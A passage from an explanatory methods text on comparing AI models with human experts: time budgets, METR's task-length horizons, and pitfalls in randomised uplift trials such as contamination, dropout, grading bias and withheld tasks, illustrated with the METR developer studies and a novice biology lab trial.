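The choice of tasks also lowers the scores a little. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If the 65% is a simple average over the 11 tasks, adding a twelfth with a score of 100% would raise it to only 68%. But if Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the average will increasingly reflect the work that models still do poorly and understate how much of the job they can do.

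### Time budgets

Time is hard to equalise because people and models use it differently. RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks, still illustrates this, although its 2024 results no longer describe current models. Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts and compared them with AI agents given the same total time.

| Total time for each side | Result |
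|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts narrowly led |
| 32 hours, over several attempts | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

A study would have found a large AI lead with a two-hour limit but a large human lead with a 32-hour limit. The experts needed time to read the code and set up their first experiment but kept improving afterwards. The agents started quickly and gained less from extra hours.

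The 32-hour comparison also uses the best human result from four experts, who each worked for eight hours, while an agent could divide its 32 hours into many shorter runs. Choosing the best result is reasonable here because experts and agents could usually check their scores while working. But one expert working for all 32 hours might have done better or worse than the best of four working separately.

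Giving an expert and a model equal hours may not make their costs equal. An hour of the expert's time may cost far more than an hour of the model's, and the model can do much more in an hour on faster hardware. A laboratory with a fixed budget would learn more from a comparison at equal cost, while one with a tight deadline would want equal hours.

#### METR's task lengths

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and developed RE-Bench, also uses human working time as a scale of difficulty. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on software and research tasks, then tested whether models could complete the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. In simplified form, the formula is:

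P(model succeeds) = logistic[β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)]

Here t is the time that people take, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of one hour and a β of 1, the model has an 88% chance of success on a 15-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 12% on a four-hour task. The formula doesn't include the model's own working time. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of success on tasks that take people two hours, but it may finish them in minutes.

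The length METR assigns to a task depends on whom it times. Contractors working on issues from METR's own software took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task that took a maintainer 20 minutes could count as anything from 100 minutes to six hours if a contractor was timed instead. The contractor's time is relevant to whether a model could replace a new hire, and the maintainer's time is relevant to whether it could replace someone who knows the code.

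#### Timing only successful attempts

METR calculates most task lengths from successful human attempts, because the time someone spends before giving up isn't the time the task takes. But leaving out the failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. If four of ten experts finish a task in two hours and the other six give up after six hours, counting only the successes gives a task length of two hours.

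| Summary | Time |
|---|---|
| Average of the successful attempts | 2 hours |
| Average over all ten, if the six had been about to finish when they stopped | 4.4 hours |
| Median expert, if everyone would finish eventually | More than 6 hours |
| Expert hours spent for each success | 11 hours |

The second row is a minimum, because the six would each have needed more than six hours. The last row is the total of 44 hours divided by the four successes. An employer who also had to pay for failed attempts would want this figure.

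If a model succeeds on half of all tasks like this one, its horizon is two hours according to the first row. Based on the median expert's time, its horizon would be more than six hours, at least three times as long. Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons had been doubling about every seven months, so a threefold difference equals about 11 months of progress at that rate. The bias is probably largest for long tasks, where more people fail, so it could also make the growth in horizons look slower than it is.

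The two hours could still be the right figure for some purposes. If the four successful experts knew the relevant software and the other six did not, an employer who can hire someone like the four should expect the task to take about two hours. The contractors' slowness on unfamiliar code biases the estimates in the opposite direction, so the net bias in METR's scale is uncertain.

Filtering also distorts the comparison of reliability. It counts only the times of experts who succeeded, so the experts look perfectly reliable, while the model is held to a 50% success rate. In the example, only 40% of the experts succeeded, so a model that completes the task half the time is more reliable than they were.

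Evaluators can report the human success rate beside the completion time, and pay a bonus for success so that people don't stop early out of boredom. They can also use survival analysis, which would count someone who stops after six hours as taking "more than six hours" instead of dropping them. Standard versions assume that people who stop would have done about as well as those who carry on. If people stop because they are stuck, that assumption is doubtful and the estimated time would still be too short.

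### Matching conditions and matching outputs

Time, tools and instructions are conditions that an evaluator sets before anyone starts work. Matching, regression and rewriting deal with the outputs afterwards. The two approaches support different claims, as the charity's choices illustrate:

| Claim | Conditions | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants would get better replies from the model than they get now | Each side works as it would in practice | Unaltered |
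| The model is better at housing law than a trained adviser | Same letters and reference material, comparable time | Graded for legal accuracy |
| Judges prefer the model's replies for reasons other than length | Either of the above | Equal in length |

Correcting for length would be over-control for the second claim if the model writes more because it covers more of the law. Even under equal conditions, judges' tastes can affect the result. An adviser with the same time and books may still lose because the judges like bullet points, so the second claim needs a test of accuracy instead of preference.

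Matching outputs also cannot make up for unequal conditions. If the advisers had ten minutes for each letter, comparing only 200-word replies would not show what they could write in an hour; researchers would have to give them that time to find out.

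## Uplift studies: what randomising people does not settle

In its uplift study, the charity randomly selects which 60 of the 120 trainees may use the model, so the two groups are alike on average at assignment. The draw may still favour one group by chance. Afterwards, trainees may break the rules, quit, or work differently because they know which group they are in.

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. The interviewees described nine kinds of difficulty and suggested ways to reduce them.

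| Difficulty | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|
| The tasks cover only some of the ways to reach the real-world outcome | Shared libraries of tasks |
| Ordinary software now includes AI, so "without AI" is hard to define | Agreed conventions for control groups |
| The people of most interest, such as attackers or busy lawyers, are hard to recruit | Natural experiments, such as a company's phased product launch |
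| Participants differ in their skill with AI, and that skill keeps changing | Measuring skill first, training everyone, or randomising within skill levels |
| The model changes during the study | Access to a fixed version |
| Controls use AI, or pick up tips from people who have it | Restricted laptops, separate groups, amnesties for those who confess |
| Participants' expectations affect how they perform | Blind grading and later analysis, both only partial answers |
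| Secrecy hides how a study was done | Different levels of detail for different readers |
| Results date quickly and may not apply to other models | Standard tasks and saved model versions |

The interviews are good evidence that experienced researchers run into these problems, but they can't show how often the problems occur or how much they shift results. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company.

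### Chance differences between the groups

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a trial by METR, shows how much an unlucky random assignment can matter. The trial included 16 developers working on large software projects they already knew well. The developers listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then allowed or banned AI for each task. The developers completed 246 tasks.

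On average, tasks took 34% longer when AI was allowed. But the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts of how long each would take without AI. Adjusting for this with a regression reduced the estimated slowdown to 19%, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

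The forecasts are safe to adjust for because the developers made them before the coin flip, so AI access can't have affected them. AI access could affect the length of the finished code, so adjusting for that would not be safe, just as it is not safe to adjust for the length of a reply.

#### Why a balance table doesn't test randomisation

Reports of trials usually include a table comparing the groups' starting characteristics, often with a P value for each difference. The P value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. But if the researchers really did randomise, any difference is due to chance. With 20 unrelated characteristics and a 5% threshold, a perfectly run trial has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" difference.

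Ignoring an imbalance because it isn't statistically significant is a mistake here, just as it is in matching. In METR's trial, the difference in forecast difficulty was not significant, yet adjusting for it nearly halved the estimate. The baseline table is useful for describing who took part, but a lack of significant differences in it doesn't show that the groups were balanced.

#### Planning for bad luck

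The charity can reduce the role of chance by testing every trainee before the study and adjusting for the result. Suppose trainees' final scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. With 60 trainees in each group, the 95% interval for the effect of access is about ±5.4 points. If the earlier test correlates at 0.8 with the final score, adjusting for it narrows the interval to about ±3.2 points. Without the adjustment, the charity would need about 330 trainees in total to get the same precision.

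As with matching, it should choose the adjustment before it sees any results.

Stratified assignment deals with the imbalance earlier, by sorting people into similar groups and randomising within each. For the six invented trainees, whose true gain from the model was four points, an unrestricted draw could give an estimate anywhere from −20 to 28. If the charity pairs them by ability (Ana with Ben, Cleo with Dev, Eve with Finn) and tosses a coin within each pair, the estimate must fall between −4 and 12.

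Neither technique changes the fact that METR's trial was one study of 16 people. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* models what repeat trials might find if AI's effects vary between studies as much as effects in medicine and economics do. It puts the probability that the average effect is a slowdown at only 66% to 79%. One trial can't show how much effects vary between studies, so the paper assumes an amount based on other fields, but some allowance for variation seems reasonable when applying the result to developers in other settings.

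### Control participants who use AI

A trainee in the charity's control group can use a chatbot on her phone, a problem researchers call contamination. It is less likely in a drug trial, where patients in the control group usually can't get hold of the drug.

Suppose access to the model raises everyone's score by ten points. Without it, 48 of the 60 controls would score 65 and the other 12 would score 40, so the control group would average 60. The model group, with the same mix of people, would average 70. But the 12 weaker controls panic and secretly use the model, which raises their scores to 50.

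| Analysis | Model group | Controls | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody had cheated | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Everyone kept in their assigned group | 70 | 62 | 8 |
| The 12 cheats removed | 70 | 65 | 5 |

The second row shows an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares people by the group they were assigned to, whatever they then did. It estimates the effect of offering access. Here it understates the effect of using the model by two points, but it keeps the randomised groups intact.

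Removing the cheats biases the comparison more, because the model group still contains its 12 weak trainees while the control group has lost its own. Some practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommend removing people who break the rules, or offering an amnesty after the study and excluding the data of those who confess. An amnesty is a good way to find out how much cheating took place, but excluding the cheats should at most be a secondary analysis.

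If the charity has a reliable count of the controls who cheated, it can correct its estimate. Everyone in the treatment group used the model, compared with 20% of controls, a difference of 80 percentage points. Dividing the measured effect of 8 by 0.8 gives the full effect of 10. This correction assumes that assignment to a group affects scores only through use of the model. It fails if controls also become discouraged when they learn that they won't have the model.

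In METR's trial, developers were allowed but not required to use AI, so the 19% slowdown is the effect of being allowed to use it. Screen recordings showed that developers used no AI in about 16% of the tasks where they could have, and three cases of cheating turned up in 54 recordings. Those rates are too low to turn a large speed-up into a slowdown.

Trainees can also contaminate each other's work without breaking a rule, for instance when one who has the model shares a useful template with one who does not. The charity could prevent this by assigning whole offices to one group or the other, but colleagues in the same office tend to get similar scores. With 12 offices of ten trainees and a modest correlation of 0.1 between colleagues' scores, the 120 trainees would provide about as much information as 63 independent ones.

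### Dropout in a laboratory trial

Participants who drop out of a study can bias its result in the same way as participants the researchers remove. If the 12 weak controls had given up instead of cheating, and their counterparts with the model had stayed, the charity would again have measured a gain of five points instead of ten.

The research organisation Active Site had to plan for this in an eight-week trial of whether language models help novices with practical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomised 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Seventy-seven could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone worked alone on five tasks.

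The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with models completed it (5.2%) and five without (6.6%). The groups did not differ significantly on any individual task either, though the model group did better on four of the five. The largest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059).

Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions. The main analysis kept them in their assigned groups, so anyone who left without finishing a task counted as not having finished it. In a second analysis, of the 128 who attended nearly everything, cell culture success was 79.7% with models and 62.5% without (P = 0.025).

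Anyone who reported only the second analysis would have claimed a significant benefit. But people attend after they are assigned to a group, so access to a model could affect who keeps attending. The groups lost almost equal numbers of people (13 and 12), which is reassuring but doesn't show that the same kinds of people left. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a threshold of P = 0.005 for new causal claims, and neither result meets it.

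Keeping everyone in the analysis is simple when the outcome is success or failure. When the outcome is a score out of 100, the charity has no score for a trainee who left. It should try to collect one anyway and, if it can't, report how the result changes under pessimistic and optimistic guesses about the missing score.

#### The contrast with benchmark scores

The result surprised many experts, because models were already doing very well on biology benchmarks. One of the researchers notes in a post for METR that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

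The two findings are compatible. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant facts in them, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. Practical skill is also hard to convey in text. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

The trial is also much weaker evidence of no effect than the success rates of 5.2% and 6.6% suggest. The researchers had planned for rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. With only nine successes, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. In an analysis devised afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical one, with an interval of 0.74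 to 2.62. The model group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

It would therefore be a mistake to read the trial as clearing those models, and the models themselves date from mid-2025.

### Changing models, uneven skill and expectations

Participants in the model group gained access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the laboratory trial ended and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. They all got each model at the same time, so the comparison between the groups remained fair. But the treatment was access to whatever models the three companies offered that summer, so the result can't be attributed to one model.

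Changes to a model are worse when the developer doesn't announce them. One of the practitioners in Paskov and colleagues' study noticed that a model was refusing more requests than before, though its name hadn't changed, and could no longer get the earlier version. If some of the charity's trainees take part before such a change and others after it, the charity should randomise separately within each period, so that the change doesn't line up with the split between the groups. It would be better still if the developer promised to keep one version available.

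Randomisation balances skill with AI across the groups on average, but the size of the effect depends on how much of that skill people have. The average effect among trainees who have barely used a chatbot may be a poor guide to the effect among the same trainees six months later. Active Site gave all participants four hours of general training before assigning them to groups. Even so, some people in the model group hardly used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image for advice.

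Participants who used AI more did no better at cell culture. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that more use does not bring more benefit. The evidence is weak, because the study did not randomise the amount of use, and people who were struggling may have asked for more help. To learn whether skill matters, researchers would have to measure it beforehand or randomly give some participants much more training.

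Participants' expectations can also affect the results. A trainee knows she is using a model, which may make her more confident or less careful. A control who thinks she was assigned to the worse condition may try less. Several developers in METR's trial said that taking part had led them to overuse AI, though the data did not clearly show whether this slowed them down.

Whether expectations are a confound depends on what the study is meant to estimate. If the charity wants to know what will happen when it hands out the software, expectations are part of the effect, because its staff will have them then too. If it wants to know how much the model's advice itself helps, expectations are a confound. Giving both groups a model, one stronger than the other, would make the groups' expectations more alike, but the study would then measure the difference between the two models rather than the effect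 of having one.

### Grading AI-assisted work

Randomly assigning people does not make their work look alike. If the model helps trainees write longer and more polished letters, the supervisor may reward the polish, and hiding the trainees' names won't prevent this. She may also recognise the model's style.

Suppose the model group averages 70 and the controls 60, and six of the ten extra points are for fluency and layout. The study has correctly measured the effect of access on the supervisor's scores, but it would be wrong to conclude that the advice improved by ten points. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that AI can raise scores through fluency or verbosity, and that researchers can mistake the rise for better performance.

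Adjusting for length would bring back post-treatment bias, since access affects length. The charity should instead add a measure that polish can't influence, such as a solicitor's count of wrong deadlines. To find out whether the trainees have learned anything, it has to test both groups later without the model, because a good score with the model may be due mostly to the model.

Some outcomes can be measured without anyone reading what participants wrote. In the laboratory trial, couriers mixed the two groups' samples together, and staff who didn't know the group assignments measured them with instruments, so how well a participant wrote could not affect the measurements. Software researchers can similarly run a program and time it.

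An automatic measure can still be a poor one. In METR's trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour of work when AI was allowed. Counting lines would have suggested a large productivity gain, even though the tasks took 19% longer. METR avoided this problem by fixing the tasks in advance and measuring how long they took. However, the developers reported their own times and knew when they had used AI.

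Physical outcomes can also be too coarse. Counting only completed sequences would have hidden the steps at which the model group got further. Graded text can capture partial progress and quality of reasoning, so a study may need both kinds of measure. Disagreement between them is also informative. If access raises a supervisor's text scores but not the number of correct deadlines, the higher scores likely reflect more polished writing.

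### Tasks and people that never enter the trial

METR began a second developer trial in August 2025, and it ran into a problem that no analysis of the assigned groups can fix. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) say the trial's data are unreliable evidence of AI's effect.

The trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (95% interval, 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both estimates are far more favourable to AI than the earlier 19% slowdown, but both intervals include zero, so AI may not have saved any time.

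But by then many developers did not want to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

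A simple case shows what this does to an estimate. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that take equally long without AI. AI saves 80% of the time on 20 of them and 10% on the other 80. The true saving is:

0.20 × 80% + 0.80 × 10% = 24%

If the developer withholds the 20 tasks on which AI helps most, the trial randomises only the other 80 and measures a saving of 10%. If the developer withholds only 10 of those 20, the trial measures a saving of about 18%.

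The coin flips are fair in each case, and the 10% estimate is correct for the tasks the developer submitted but not for their whole job. A larger trial would only narrow the interval around 10%. Intention-to-treat analysis can't help either, because nobody assigned the unsubmitted tasks to a group.

Other problems arose after assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which AI was banned, and one finished none of them. Developers who ran AI agents often worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates. That seems right, given which developers and tasks were missing, but the data don't show how much larger it was.

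#### Which tasks should count

Even with every task included, there may be no single measure of uplift, because people choose different work once they have AI. A separate note by METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pieces of code, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for code but doesn't change the time for documents. She still spends four hours on each kind of work, so she now produces four documents and eight pieces of code.

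old mix of tasks: 8 hours without AI / 6 hours with it = 33% more productive

new mix of tasks: 12 hours without AI / 8 hours with it = 50% more productive

Under simplifying assumptions, the gain in the value of her work lies between the two. Using the old mix leaves out the benefit of shifting towards code, while using the new mix counts the full time saved on code that she might not have thought worth writing by hand. The gap can be wide. If a piece of code originally took five hours and AI cuts that to one, the same kind of calculation gives gains of 67% and 200%.

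If a trial lets developers submit whatever they are working on now, its tasks will tend towards the new mix of tasks, except for those the developers hold back. The new mix and the holding back push the estimate in opposite directions, which is another reason to decide in advance which tasks the estimand covers.

#### Giving everyone the same task

METR has considered paying more for shorter, more intensive trials. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but they would be more reluctant to join, and the results would be less precise.

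METR has since tried a third option. In the pilot for its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training program run faster. The pilot randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

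Participants couldn't withhold the task, and nobody had to give up AI to take part. The outcome was the program's running time, so polished prose couldn't improve it. This design narrows the result, which covers one task and measures the advantage of a newer model over an older one rather than of having AI at all.
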